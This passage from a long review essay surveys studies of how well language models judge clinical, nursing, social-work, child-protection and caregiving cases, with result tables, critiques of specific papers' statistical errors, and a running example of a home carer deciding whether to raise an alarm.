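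The emergency result is good evidence that by late 2024 a language model could interpret a short written record at least as well as a good physician given only the same record. But physicians usually see the patient and, as Brodeur and colleagues mention, hear how distressed the person is.

### How sure the models are

One way to test how far a carer can trust a model's advice is to ask the model for probabilities. Brodeur and colleagues gave o1-preview five cases that 553 practitioners had already answered, including 61 nurse practitioners or physician assistants. The task was to estimate the chance of an illness before and after a test result. o1-preview's estimates were about as good as GPT-4's overall, and much better than both GPT-4's and the practitioners' when estimating the chance of a heart condition after a test result. The practitioners' estimates varied far more than either model's.

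Less variation is an advantage because it means less noise. But the experiment compared many people with repeated answers from one model, so the people would naturally differ more. A service that relied on one model would also repeat its mistakes with every patient, while different nurses make different mistakes. allenlimd notes that every group in this experiment, human or machine, overestimated the chance of rare conditions.

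The ER-Reason results suggest that not all newer models share the tendency McCoy found to treat everything as a clue. With long reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered that the evidence changed the likelihood of a diagnosis in 737 of the 787 questions. GPT-5.2 did so in only 323 with reasoning and 354 without it. Answering "no change" more often isn't necessarily better, because a model can also ignore a fact that matters. Despite the large difference in how often they answered "no change", GPT-5.2 and Claude with long reasoning had almost the same agreement with the physicians, at 0.68 and 0.65.

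A model's behaviour may indicate uncertainty that its answer doesn't state. Warner and colleagues found that models tend to write more on questions they get wrong, and that some models, especially small ones and Grok 4, were sensitive to the order of the options in a multiple-choice question. A provider could check for uncertainty by asking the same question twice with the options in a different order, and passing the case to a person if the answers differ. This check would miss mistakes that the model makes every time.

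### Urgency, escalation and ethical conflict

Most of these tests cover doctors' work, particularly diagnosis. Nurses and carers more often decide whom to attend to first and whether to call for help. Researchers have mostly tested specialised nursing models with multiple-choice exams, which only partly assess such decisions.

Sorting patients on arrival is a nursing task that researchers can test with existing records. Mehandru and colleagues asked eight models to rate emergency patients from 1 (critical) to 5 (not urgent). Seven of them matched the recorded rating for 60 to 63 percent of patients. A mismatch isn't always the model's mistake, because the recorded rating is only one clinician's decision. Unlike the models, the clinician also knew how many beds and staff were free that day.

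The models leaned towards caution. Mehandru and colleagues checked how often a model was right about both where a patient should go next and the kind of diagnosis. They did this separately for 2,258 sicker patients and 1,027 less sick ones:

| Model | Sicker patients | Less sick patients | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 87% | 37% | 72% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning first | 80% | 52% | 71% |

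The last column follows from the other two and the size of each group. Reasoning led the model to keep fewer healthy people in but to send home more people who needed to stay, and it did not make the model more accurate overall. Which version is better depends on how much worse it is to send a sick person home than to keep a healthy one in.

Cortico's *MedSafe-Dx Leaderboard* ranks models on whether they escalate dangerous cases. A model loses 7 points for missing a serious case completely, and 1 point for escalating a harmless case or escalating a serious one for the wrong reason. Serious and harmless cases carry equal weight. A model that escalated every case and always named the right danger would score 42.7, so this is one of the few tests on which a model can't do well by always escalating.

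Several models released in the second half of 2026 score far above that. Claude Opus 5.5 has the highest score, 73.5, but it can't be reliably distinguished from the scores of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Fable 5.1, or OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. More expensive models don't always score higher. These models can evidently tell many dangerous written cases from harmless ones.

The points also determine what counts as good judgment. Let p be the chance that Mrs Hale has something serious, and leave aside the penalty for naming the wrong danger. Staying silent costs 7p on average and raising the alarm costs 1 − p, so a model should raise the alarm if

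7p > 1 − p, which means p > 1/8

Dina put the chance at one in ten, just below that threshold, so by these rules she should wait. If a complete miss lost 20 points instead of 7, she should ring at once. The model can be very good at estimating the chance, but Cortico already sets how much a missed illness counts against a needless alarm. The rules also leave out Mrs Hale's fear of hospital and the client waiting in bed.

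A script concordance test could examine how a model itself weighs facts. Fournier and colleagues say the format would suit ethical questions as well as diagnosis. A question might begin with the option of respecting Mrs Hale's wish not to call her daughter. The new fact could be that she said the same last month and was in hospital two days later, or that the daughter shouted at her on Sunday. A panel of experienced carers would say how far each fact should change the decision.

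The scoring suits such questions because it allows for reasonable disagreement. If five carers think the hospital stay makes ringing more reasonable and five think it makes no difference, both answers earn full marks. But a model would also earn marks for sharing the panel's prejudices. A panel made up only of staff might find it easier to overrule Mrs Hale than one that included people of her age.

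### Who noticed the cues

In a script concordance question, the writer has already chosen the fact to consider and the explanation to test it against. Even more of this selection is done in advance in a teaching case. Steven Novella, the neurologist who wrote the article in Science-Based Medicine, says that teachers present cases "tied in a bow", and may shape them without realising it because they know how the case ends. Brodeur and colleagues warn that models may do worse with messy data than with cases that clinicians have cleaned up.

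Deciding what to leave out is part of the skill. BMJ Future Health (2026) notes that patients may add distracting details because they don't know what matters. McCoy's red herrings test the skill directly, but with one irrelevant fact at a time, whereas Mrs Hale's kitchen contains hundreds.

The emergency records are closer to real work because clinicians wrote them while treating the patients, not for a test. But to assess patients on arrival, o1 and the two physicians read only the main complaint, the vital signs and a nurse's note. The model's lead over the physicians was largest at this stage, when all three depended most on what a nurse had noticed.

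## Tests of language models on social-service judgment

Examiners can seldom check a social worker's judgment the way they can check a doctor's list of possible illnesses against the final diagnosis. Researchers have therefore marked language models against whatever standard was available, such as an official answer key, a council's later decisions or the opinion of the person at risk. A model can do well by some of these standards and still be of little use to a family.

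### Licensing exams

In *AI and Cultural Context*, Qi, Perron and colleagues (2024) gave eight models from that year, four Chinese and four Western, 160 questions from China's national licensing exam for social workers, which has an official answer key. Half the questions covered law and policy, and half covered applied knowledge. The pass mark was 60 out of 100 on each half. Seven models passed both halves, and DeepSeek-2.5 missed the pass mark on the applied half by half a point. Six of the eight did better on law and policy than on applied knowledge.

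In one applied question, a client called Li has HIV and begs his social worker, Zhou, to keep it secret. Li's wife suspects an affair and hopes that getting pregnant will save the marriage. Candidates choose from five actions, including telling the wife directly and introducing Li to a support group with his permission. Zhou's hardest problem may be what to say the next time Li's wife talks about having a baby, but none of the options addresses that. Qi and colleagues left out the exam's section of longer scenarios because it needs a different method of testing.

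Chinese social work professionals reviewed the models' explanations for their wrong answers and judged that about a third of these answers rested on valid professional reasoning, though the reviewers agreed with each other only moderately. The answer key accepts only one answer in some situations where good social workers might do different things. Several models made a less excusable mistake in questions about inheritance, where they favoured sons over daughters although Chinese law gives them equal rights.

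Qi and colleagues also showed the models only the answer options, without the questions. The best models scored 37.5 percent, compared with about 20 percent for random guessing. In an earlier study they cite, ChatGPT scored 73.3 percent on the US licensing exam in this way. A model that can find almost three quarters of the answers without seeing the questions has learned to recognize the kind of answer examiners consider right, so its score on the full exam is weak evidence of its judgment.

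### Twelve referrals to an English council

Recognising an examiner's style is less help with forecasts than with exam questions. Wilkins and Benett (2025), in *Making Accurate Judgements in Child Welfare*, gave ChatGPT 3.5 the twelve real referrals from the largest Cardiff study. They told it to act as an experienced child protection social worker in England and asked how likely various later events were. They compared its Brier scores with those of the 581 social workers who had answered the same questions.

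In one referral, a mental health nurse was worried about 11-year-old Aadesh and his siblings. Their uncle had a serious mental illness and was using and selling drugs in the family home, and their mother was too frightened to ask him to leave. The questions included whether the council would hold a strategy meeting within 12 weeks and whether Aadesh would come into care within six months.

The table gives the Brier scores, where lower is better:

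| Referral | Main concern | ChatGPT | Average social worker | Most accurate social worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salma | Sexual exploitation | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.01 |
| Unborn Clarke | High-risk pregnancy, mother's mental health | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.04 |
| Taryn | Domestic abuse, son's behaviour | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Stephanie | Physical abuse | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| Aadesh | Domestic abuse, mental illness, drugs | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
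| Emelia | Domestic abuse, parenting | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| Omar | Mother's learning disability, domestic abuse | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Malalai | Physical abuse, self-harm | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| Poppy | Domestic abuse, parents' drinking | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.06 |
| William | Domestic abuse | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.20 |
| Unborn Wooten | Pregnant young person in care | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Ava | Neglect | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.32 |
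| Overall | | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.22 |

ChatGPT did better than the average social worker and much worse than the best one. Wilkins and Benett calculated that chance alone would produce a gap this large from the average about 6.5 percent of the time (p = 0.065), so it isn't statistically significant by the usual 5 percent standard.

Their paper contains several errors. They count 11 referrals on which ChatGPT beat the average, but one of these, Unborn Wooten, is a tie to two decimal places. For the same referral, the "most accurate" social worker has a worse score than the average, which is impossible. They also report 32 degrees of freedom for their statistical test, but two sets of 12 scores should give 22. The test doesn't account for both sets of scores coming from the same referrals. Comparing the scores in the table referral by referral gives a p-value just above 0.05, so the result is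 still borderline.

A worked example in the paper uses the same four percentages as Dina's forecast for Mrs Hale, which scored 0.24, but Wilkins and Benett get 0.32. They add the percentages for the three options that didn't happen (12 + 2 + 26 = 40 percent) and square the total instead of squaring each one. The formula they print is correct, so the mistake may affect only the example. If they scored all the questions with several options this way, those scores would be too high for both ChatGPT and the social workers, and the true gap could be larger or smaller than 0.07.

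Even at face value, 0.42 is a modest score. Someone who hadn't read the referrals and gave every event in the survey a 31 percent chance would score about 0.43 if each option counted as a separate yes-or-no question. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that ChatGPT may have beaten the average social worker mainly by exaggerating less.

The average score is also easy to beat. Suppose one social worker gives an event a 20 percent chance, another gives it an 80 percent chance, and it happens. They score 1.28 and 0.08, which average 0.68. If they had averaged their forecasts to 50 percent, they would have scored 0.5. An averaged forecast can never score worse than the average of the individual scores, and it scores much better when people disagree a lot. ChatGPT might therefore have scored worse than the average forecast of even a small team. Wilkins and Benett acknowledge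 that ChatGPT's score might have improved in the same way if they had asked it each question several times and averaged the answers.

### What the council would do

The twelve referrals came with 60 questions. Of these, 34 were about the council's decisions, such as whether it would assess the family, make a plan, hold a strategy meeting or take the child into care. Another nine were about whether a social worker would manage to contact or visit a parent. Only one, on Taryn's school attendance, was directly about whether something in a child's life would get better, and none were about whether a child came to harm.

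A forecaster could therefore score well by predicting the council's mistakes. Wilkins and Benett suspect that some social workers instead said what they themselves would do about the referral. This would have made their scores worse, though deciding what to do is closer to a social worker's job than guessing what a particular council did in 2020.

The result is therefore weak evidence for or against the model's judgment. The comparison used ChatGPT 3.5, which is many generations behind current models, and nobody appears to have repeated it with a newer one.

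### Ranking homeless households

St. Louis has too few supported-housing places for all its homeless households, so staff have to decide who gets one. In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) gave language models two versions of this decision.

Pokharel and colleagues tested eight language models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on ten pairs of households. For each pair, the model had to place one household in transitional housing, which lasts longer and comes with more support, and send the other to an emergency shelter. Each model judged every pair ten times. In an earlier study, 458 people recruited online had made the same choices.

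When the models saw only facts such as income, disability and number of children, they favoured the household at greater risk of future homelessness in some pairs and the one at lower risk in others, much as people had. When the models saw only a forecast of that risk, each became very consistent. GPT-3.5 nearly always chose to house the household at higher risk, while the other seven favoured the one at lower risk.

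Giving priority to the people in most danger is defensible, and so is giving it to those most likely to stay housed. US federal policy requires services to take vulnerability into account, but a service that switched from GPT-3.5 to another model could have reversed its priorities without anyone deciding to.

The second test used real questionnaires that homeless people in St. Louis had filled in between 2021 and 2024. Because these were confidential, the researchers ran the models on their own computers and could use only two small ones, Llama 3 with 8 billion weights and a DeepSeek model with 7 billion. Both date from 2024 or earlier. The larger models from the first test were not tested on these questionnaires, so the results don't show how well those models or current ones would do.

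Each small model compared about 40 percent of all possible pairs of households and chose which one to prioritise. The researchers combined the choices into a ranking, much like a league table in which beating a strong team counts for more. Then they ran the whole procedure again. They measured agreement between rankings with a correlation that is 1 if the order is identical, 0 if there is no relationship and −1 if the order is reversed:

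| Group | Households | Llama, first run against second | DeepSeek, first run against second | Models against official scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single adults | 325 | 0.25 | 0.48 | −0.19 to 0.16 |
| Families | 698 | 0.13 | 0.28 | −0.20 to 0.22 |
| Young people | 561 | 0.20 | 0.03 | −0.16 to 0.07 |

With agreement of 0.03 between DeepSeek's two lists, a young person near the top of the first could be almost anywhere on the second, so no service could justify such a ranking to the person placed 400th.

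The official scores came from two points systems, one of which, the VI-SPDAT, more than a thousand North American communities have used. A ranking that hardly agrees with itself can't agree closely with anything else. As a rule of thumb,

highest correlation to expect with another measure ≈ √(correlation between the two runs)

This gives a limit of about 0.16 for DeepSeek's rankings of young people, so inconsistency alone would explain their poor match with the official scores. For its rankings of single adults, the limit is about 0.69 but the highest actual figure was 0.16, so something else was wrong too.

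Part of the reason may be that the models were asked which household to prioritise for transitional housing but weren't told that the local policy was to put the most vulnerable first. A new staff member who didn't know the policy might also have ranked people differently. The official scores are also an imperfect standard, since critics say the VI-SPDAT is biased against some groups and oversimplifies people's needs.

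Pokharel and colleagues then checked how well each ranking predicted whom the caseworkers had placed in intensive housing programmes. Their measure is the chance that a household given a place ranks above one that wasn't, so a random ranking would score 0.5. For single adults, the VI-SPDAT scored 0.69, Llama 0.62 and DeepSeek between 0.51 and 0.52. For families and young people, neither the models nor the official scores got above 0.57. Caseworkers may have known things that weren't in the questionnaires, but who gets a place also depends heavily on what is vacant that week. Nobody compared the rankings with what later happened to the households, so the test can't show whether the caseworkers chose well.

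Researchers can keep data confidential without using a weak model. The researchers who studied the Zurich child protection reports also kept everything on their own computers, and their best model judged parents' cooperation nearly as consistently as trained reviewers did. That task was easier than ranking households, because the model only had to apply a written definition to a report. To rank households fairly, it would have to weigh an abusive relationship against a chronic illness.

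### Designing a prediction for child welfare

A related test asked newer models to write the forecasting program instead of making the forecasts. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) described a prediction problem to 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-6 Astra, and asked for code and an explanation. In the child welfare version, an agency has to decide which referrals to investigate, so it needs to know how much risk a child would face if the agency did nothing.

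The agency's records don't directly show how children would fare without its help, because some of the children in them were fine only because the agency helped. One remedy is to train the program only on records of children whose referrals the agency didn't investigate.

The researchers gave no hint about this problem at first. None of the six models they tested in August 2026 dealt with it in any of their child welfare programs. The five newer models they added in September did so 23 percent of the time. The newer models dealt with a similar healthcare problem 2 percent of the time and an employment problem 78 percent of the time.

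In most of their failures, the newer models had identified the problem. In 57 percent of their child welfare responses, the explanation mentioned that past decisions affect outcomes, but the code didn't correct for this. GPT-6 Astra stated in one response that its program predicted risk under the agency's past practice, not risk without services. A busy manager might look only at the risk scores and miss the warning. Zhang and Coston cite a randomised study in which expert analysts followed their AI assistant's arbitrary preferences in 86 percent of choices about how to do an analysis.

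When the request briefly described how the agency's decisions affect what happens to children, the newer models almost always wrote a suitable program. With full instructions, every model succeeded 99 or 100 percent of the time. The models could evidently use the method but needed some indication that the situation called for it. In Aristotle's terms, they had the general truth but often failed to apply it to the particular case. A good human analyst might also have asked the agency which risk it meant, but the test didn't allow the models to ask.

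The remedy can fail if social workers investigate some homes because of a justified unease that they never record in the file. A model could then pass Zhang and Coston's test perfectly and still produce a program that underestimates the danger to children in those homes.

### Danger in written accounts

In *Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment*, Vowels, Vohra and colleagues (2026) used the opinion of the person at risk as the standard. They recruited 180 people who had ever been suicidal or harmed themselves, suffered violence from a partner, or misused alcohol or drugs. Participants answered detailed questions and rated the greatest danger they had been in as none, low, medium or high. The researchers turned each person's answers into a short case and asked two older models, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, to assess it.

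GPT-4 and Claude both identified the type of risk in every case. This wasn't difficult, since each case involved one main risk, which was usually stated outright. One begins with a woman at a mental health clinic who says she is having suicidal thoughts. GPT-4 agreed with the participants on the severity of the danger 84 percent of the time, and Claude 81 percent. Agreement was lowest on suicide and self-harm, at 80 percent for GPT-4 and 78 percent for Claude.

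These figures are hard to judge because no clinicians rated the same cases, and a model that always answered "high" would have done well if most participants had rated their own danger as high. The paper also reports a measure of agreement corrected for chance, which is higher than the uncorrected figure throughout. The ordinary version of this measure can never exceed the uncorrected figure, but a version that gives credit for near misses can.

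People may also misjudge the danger they are in. In another case, Louise's partner hits her, takes her earnings and controls where she goes, but she doesn't believe that her life is in immediate danger. A domestic abuse worker might disagree with her. Participants in the study rated danger that had already passed, which may have made their ratings more accurate. But a model that agreed with someone like Louise could be repeating her mistake.

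In a second study, 111 of the participants read what a model had written about their own case. About 87 percent agreed with the actions it suggested, and 71 percent felt understood. Some of the others called the replies generic or robotic. Participants rated the accuracy of the written cases at only 3.2 out of 5, so the models had been responding to somewhat inaccurate descriptions of their lives.

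Finally, research assistants played 40 of these people in conversations with a chatbot built on GPT-4o, which had a list of questions to ask. It asked all the required questions about suicide, 95 percent of those about partner violence and 87 percent of those about drugs and alcohol. Some of the omissions were plainly mistakes. When a client said that they no longer used drugs, the chatbot sometimes moved on without asking when they had stopped. In another conversation, the client said they didn't feel safe with their partner, and the chatbot abandoned the list to ask what would help them feel safer. Many counsellors would have done the same, but they would have needed to return to the list later.

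*CRADLE Bench* (2025) compares models' labels with those of clinicians, which it treats as the standard, on Reddit posts that may describe a crisis. One post was about sexual behaviour between a child of 7 and another of 11 or 12. The clinicians labelled it as harassment between minors, while the GPT and Claude models also labelled it as child abuse. Such errors were common. Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion weights, was right only 38 percent of the time when it labelled a post as child abuse, and it missed a third of the posts that the clinicians had labelled that way.

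An unnecessary label does little harm if it only prompts a person to read the post, but it can do a good deal if it sends a social worker to a family's home. The models also had trouble distinguishing suicidal thoughts that implied an immediate risk from more general despair. That mistake could be more serious, because the distinction affects how quickly somebody needs to act.

Some kinds of abuse may be easier to detect in words than others. *Conversational AI for Child Abuse Detection Through Multistage Counseling* compares several models on counselling dialogues, using a score that is 1 when a model makes no errors and falls with missed cases and false alarms. The best scores were 0.91 for neglect, 0.92 for emotional abuse, 0.98 for physical abuse and 1 for sexual abuse. A child can report being hit, but neglect is largely a lack of care, and a child who has never had regular meals may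 not think to mention this.

### Bias when information is thin

More than half of England's councils use language models to support social workers, according to LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care* (2025). LSE researchers found that when Google's model Gemma summarised case notes, it played down women's physical and mental health problems compared with men's. It used words such as "disabled", "unable" and "complex" more often for men. Mrs Hale could lose Dina's visits if a summary of her notes leaves out that she is unable to wash herself and the person who decides her hours of care reads only the summary.

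*Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026), a study in a neighbouring field, tested 11 leading models on emergency calls in English and Mandarin, varying people's apparent religion, gender and race. The models showed systematic bias when the incident's seriousness was unclear, but very little when the call made the priority obvious. Gender bias was much stronger in Mandarin and racial bias was stronger in English, so a model that passes a bias check in one language could fail it in another.

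*Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern in advice to school students. Six models were less likely to associate students from poorer families with ambitious plans after school. The effect was strongest when the models had little other information about the student.

Referrals to children's services are often short and ambiguous, as Aadesh's was, so models might be especially prone to bias when judging them. There seem to be no direct tests on child protection referrals, but one would be easy to run. A researcher could give a model the same referral many times, change only the family's name or the parents' jobs, and compare the estimates of risk. If the bias comes mainly from lack of information, the estimates should move closer together as the researcher adds facts about the child. In that case, a model that asked the nurse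 two or three questions about Aadesh before giving an opinion might be fairer than one that answered at once.

### Advice to family carers

Relatives do much of the world's care work, usually without training. Nearly one in four American adults looks after a family member, according to *RubRIX* (2026), which presents a clinician-guided scheme for finding risks in AI replies to carers. Carers' questions rarely have a single right answer, and researchers have often compared how answers sound.

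*One Question, Four Voices* (Ni, Park and colleagues, 2026) used 85 questions from an online forum for people who care for someone with dementia. For each, it compared answers from another carer, a physician, ChatGPT and CareGPT, a version of GPT-4 that could look up earlier discussions between carers. The carers told stories about what had happened to them and when, and covered more topics, including money, legal problems and daily chores. The physicians were brief and kept to clinical advice. Both AI systems wrote long, formal, tidy replies that scored higher than the carers' for politeness and emotional support, and about as high as the physicians' for information.

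Access to carers' discussions barely changed how the model answered. This counts against the hope that a model will pick up carers' way of thinking just from being given their conversations. But CareGPT only looked up the discussions, and a model trained on them might have changed more. Sounding less like a carer also doesn't make advice worse, and the study didn't measure whether the answers were right or helped anyone.

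The choice of judges matters here too. *Evaluating Large Language Models to Support Dementia Caregivers* (Oh, Hong and colleagues, 2025) had ten health professionals and only two carers assess replies from ChatGPT-4o and an enhanced version of it. Professionals can spot dangerous advice about medicines more reliably than most relatives can, but a relative is more likely to know that nobody can follow a nine-point plan while their father with dementia is trying to leave the house.

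*The PDC30 Chatbot* compared three chatbots for families affected by dementia, using 21 questions that included "Why is my wife acting like a different person". The developers had restricted their own chatbot, which used GPT-4o, to dementia and caregiving, and it readily interpreted vague questions in that context. This helps when dementia is the cause. But if the wife changed suddenly, she may have delirium and need a doctor, and a chatbot that assumes every question is about dementia could easily miss it. A useful reply would first ask when the change started.

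Carers ask for permission as well as information. A daughter whose mother has dementia might want to hear that it is all right to say the mother's dead husband is at work. *When AI Tells You What You Want to Hear* (2026) describes a scheme for scoring replies about practices that mislead people with dementia. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, awards up to seven points for things such as acknowledging the deception, suggesting honest alternatives first and warning against using the practice mainly to save on staff. The scheme can catch a model that simply approves whatever the carer proposes. But a long reply could earn all seven points by mentioning everything on the list, without telling the daughter what to say when her mother asks where he is.

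## Language models in conversation with people and in working services

A person who asks for advice may leave out the fact that matters, misunderstand the answer or ignore it. Written cases avoid these difficulties, but studies of conversations and working services include some of them. To judge success, some of these studies measure whether people like a model's reply, while others measure whether symptoms improve or someone makes the right decision.

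### Comforting words

In *When ELIZA meets therapists*, Hatch, Goodman and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT-4 and 13 professionals to reply to 18 short accounts of couples in trouble. Most of the professionals were clinical psychologists, and all had at least five years' experience of therapy. Then 830 American adults read replies without knowing who had written them. They could rarely tell ChatGPT's replies from the therapists', and they generally rated ChatGPT's higher on qualities that matter in most kinds of therapy, such as empathy and sensitivity to cultural differences.

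The therapists knew about the contest, and for each couple only the reply that other therapists voted for went forward. ChatGPT had a similar advantage, because the research team picked the best of several replies it produced. Its instructions also defined the qualities at length and told it to do its best on them.

But the couples were invented, and only 18 percent of the judges had ever been in couple therapy, so the study measured how much bystanders liked a single written reply. Hatch and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT's choice of words, including their emotional tone, may explain its higher ratings. A therapist sometimes has to say something that one partner will hate hearing, and a stranger might well rate that reply lower. The ELIZA of the title was a 1960s program that imitated a therapist using very simple rules, and its inventor was struck by how easily it created an illusion of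 understanding.

An earlier study that Hatch and colleagues cite came closer to real therapy. Five relationship therapists assessed a whole session with an AI therapist without being told it was an AI. They rated its skills highly, and only two of them guessed that it was a machine. But they were judging its technique, and one session is too short to show whether a couple gets on better afterwards.

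Amit Goldenberg, a psychologist at Harvard Business School, studied the narrower skill of helping people see an upsetting event in a better light. *AI Helps Human Caregivers Reframe Patient Experiences* (Sidik, 2026) describes the experiment, in which ChatGPT-4 and human volunteers replied to short complaints, such as one from a person whose friend had promised a birthday dinner and then forgot. A helpful reply might be that the friend probably had a busy week, and that the offer alone shows she cares. The volunteers then judged one another's replies and ChatGPT's. They considered ChatGPT's more effective, empathic and original than 80 percent of the human replies.

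These volunteers weren't therapists, so this comparison is easier for ChatGPT to win than the one with couples. ChatGPT's wording was slightly more formal (it tended to use "perhaps" rather than "maybe"), and Goldenberg suspects that people take sophisticated language as a sign that the writer is reliable. When the researchers told people which replies came from AI, ChatGPT's lead shrank. Goldenberg concludes that people want the replies to come from another human.

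Nobody in the experiment could check whether a reply was true. The friend may have had a busy week, or she may forget every year. Suppose Mrs Hale says that her daughter never visits any more, and Dina's phone suggests replying that the daughter must be very busy. That would probably comfort Mrs Hale, but it would also end the discussion of her daughter just when Dina might have learned why Mrs Hale doesn't want her daughter to know she is unwell.

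Goldenberg would use the skill to support people rather than replace them. Volunteers on grief and addiction helplines sometimes end a call when the conversation turns dark because they don't know what to say. A model could suggest a sentence, and the volunteer, who has heard the caller's voice, could decide whether to use it.

### Symptoms and decisions

A trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot developed at Dartmouth College, enrolled adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They either used Therabot for four weeks or joined a waiting list. Those who used it improved more on symptom questionnaires, which are much better evidence of benefit than strangers' opinions of a written passage. But people on the waiting list got no treatment, so the trial can't show how Therabot compares with a therapist, or how much of the benefit came from having something to talk to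 every day. Staff also monitored the conversations so that they could step in if someone was in danger, which means the trial tested the chatbot under human supervision.

Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford gave members of the public medical scenarios written by doctors and asked what might be wrong and what kind of help to seek, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Language models given the scenarios directly nearly always named a relevant condition, but people who consulted the same models did no better than people who used whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

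Part of the problem was that people often left out details the model needed. The replies could also mix good suggestions with bad ones and leave the user to choose. The participants were acting out a scenario, and someone with real chest pain might describe it in more detail, or in less. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. Still, the experiment separates two of the claims about practical judgment more cleanly than any test on written cases, because the model and the medical facts were the same in both conditions and only the conversation differed.

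Dina would give the model better information than most of these participants did, because she has seen many unwell clients. But she might still type "82, tired, slept badly, is this anything?" and get a sensible reply about sleep. The model would need to ask what Mrs Hale is usually like.

### An assistant that doesn't wait for questions

OpenAI and Penda Health, a company that runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, tried an assistant that ran in the background of the electronic record. It checked the patient's symptoms, diagnosis and treatment as the clinician entered them, so the clinician didn't have to think of a question or even suspect a mistake. The assistant then showed a green, yellow or red signal, with red for problems that the clinician ought to look at before going on.

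Doctors who later reviewed the clinics' records found fewer diagnostic and treatment errors among clinicians who had the assistant than among those who didn't. Patients' reports of how they were doing did not clearly differ between the two groups. Most people who visit a primary care clinic get better anyway, so detecting a health benefit would take a very large study. OpenAI was helping to evaluate a product built on its own model.

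The assistant and the reviewing doctors both relied on what the clinician had recorded. If a clinician missed that a child was limp and wrote only "fever, two days", the assistant couldn't have flagged the omission, and the reviewers would probably not have counted it as an error. The study is good evidence that a model can improve the interpretation of a live case when a clinician is there to examine the patient and act. It can't show whether the model made clinicians more observant, although a well-timed prompt to check a child's breathing might do so.

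### A risk score for child protection teams

In child protection, the best experiments with machine advice have used risk scores from statistical formulas, not language models. These scores usually leave out most of what a social worker knows about the case, which makes them useful for finding out what that knowledge adds.

Teams of about five workers in one large Colorado county meet on weekday mornings to decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. They read out what the caller said, look up the family's history and discuss what to do. They investigate about 30 percent of the reports. Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together?*, tested whether the teams would make better decisions if they had a risk score from 1 to 20 for each child. The score came from a formula that developers had fitted to about 500,000 past records to estimate each child's chance of entering foster care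 within two years. If one child later entered care and another didn't, the formula would give the first child the higher risk about 76 percent of the time.

For 17 months, a computer decided at random whether the team could see a family's score. The trial covered 4,681 children named in 2,832 referrals. Grimon and Mills then compared what happened to the two groups, mostly by using hospital records that the teams had never seen:

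| Outcome | Score hidden | Score available |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital admissions for injury, per 100 children | 16.6 | 13.2 |
| Children in the worst 1% on an index of harm | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| Investigated children on whom the investigator found an injury | 6.0% | 11.1% |

The right-hand column shows the average for children whose scores were hidden plus the estimated effect. The harm index combines six kinds of hospital visit that researchers have linked to maltreatment, including injuries, avoidable emergency visits and exposure to drugs.

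The fall in injuries could be due to chance, which would produce a difference this large about 7 percent of the time. The fall in the overall index was small but met the usual 5 percent standard. Grimon and Mills had not planned the comparison of the worst-off children in advance, so the 60 percent drop there is less certain. The third result is reassuring because it comes from a different source, the investigators, who recorded the injuries they found. They didn't normally see the scores, so the teams had apparently sent them to children in more danger.

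Surprisingly, the teams did not do this by investigating more families with high scores. They were no more likely to investigate families with high scores than families with low ones, whether or not they could see the score. The total number of investigations hardly changed either.

The formula did not use the report that had just come in, which was what the team had to judge. State law requires an investigation if there is a clear allegation of sexual abuse, even if the family has no history and a score of 1. A family with a long history may score 20 even when the latest caller describes nothing that counts as abuse or neglect. Many high-scoring families had also been investigated recently, so another visit might have added little. A worker who takes a recent investigation into account is judging whether a visit would help, which is a different question from how much danger the child is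 in.

Grimon and Mills think the score helped by saving workers the effort of piecing together a family's past, so they could concentrate on how the new report fitted with it. The teams' notes support this to some extent. When the score was available, notes were about 4 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and about 4 points more likely to contain words about time, such as "new" and "prior". Almost all the benefit to children came in harder cases, such as those whose notes contained a question mark or a word like "unclear". Counting words is a crude way to study a conversation, and the score may have worked partly by reminding workers to look at the family's history at all.

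When the teams could see the score, they also investigated low-scoring Black children much less often, at about the same rate as other low-scoring children. Only 170 children in the trial were recorded as Black, so the size of this change is very uncertain.

The law would not allow an experiment in which the score alone decided, so Grimon and Mills used the trial's data to estimate how well such a system would have done. They concluded that the teams with the score would probably have done better than it. This estimate is weaker evidence than the trial itself, but it suggests that the workers contributed something that a well-made formula lacked.

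### What caseworkers said about the scores

For *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) transcribed recordings of 41 team meetings in Douglas County, another Colorado county that used a similar score. The teams discussed 207 referrals and spent about 12 minutes on each. Some teams, chosen at random, could look up the score after they had discussed the case and formed a view.

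Only two decisions changed because of a high score. In one, a team had decided not to investigate an allegation of physical abuse, then saw a score of 16 and reconsidered the fact that nobody could rule out abuse as the cause of the child's cuts. In the other, a score of 20 made a worker uncomfortable about leaving an allegation of sexual abuse to colleagues who already had an open case on the child. The team alerted those colleagues and proposed a joint investigation.

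Scores in the middle of the range annoyed people. "That's a very neutral number for me," one worker said of a 12. When a score matched the team's view, the workers said so and moved on without questioning it, but when it didn't, they usually looked for a reason why it was wrong. Some made a game of guessing the number before looking it up.

Their reasons show what they thought the formula was missing:

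- They weighed who had made the report. They trusted police officers and health workers more than adults in the middle of a divorce.
- They knew what help a family was already getting, or could get without an investigation.
- They considered how facts combined. A parent who drinks regularly wasn't enough for an investigation, but a parent who drives the child while drunk was.
- They worked out where the child actually slept, and therefore which adult's past mattered.
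- They had a sense of what is normal for a child of a certain age and for a parent under strain.

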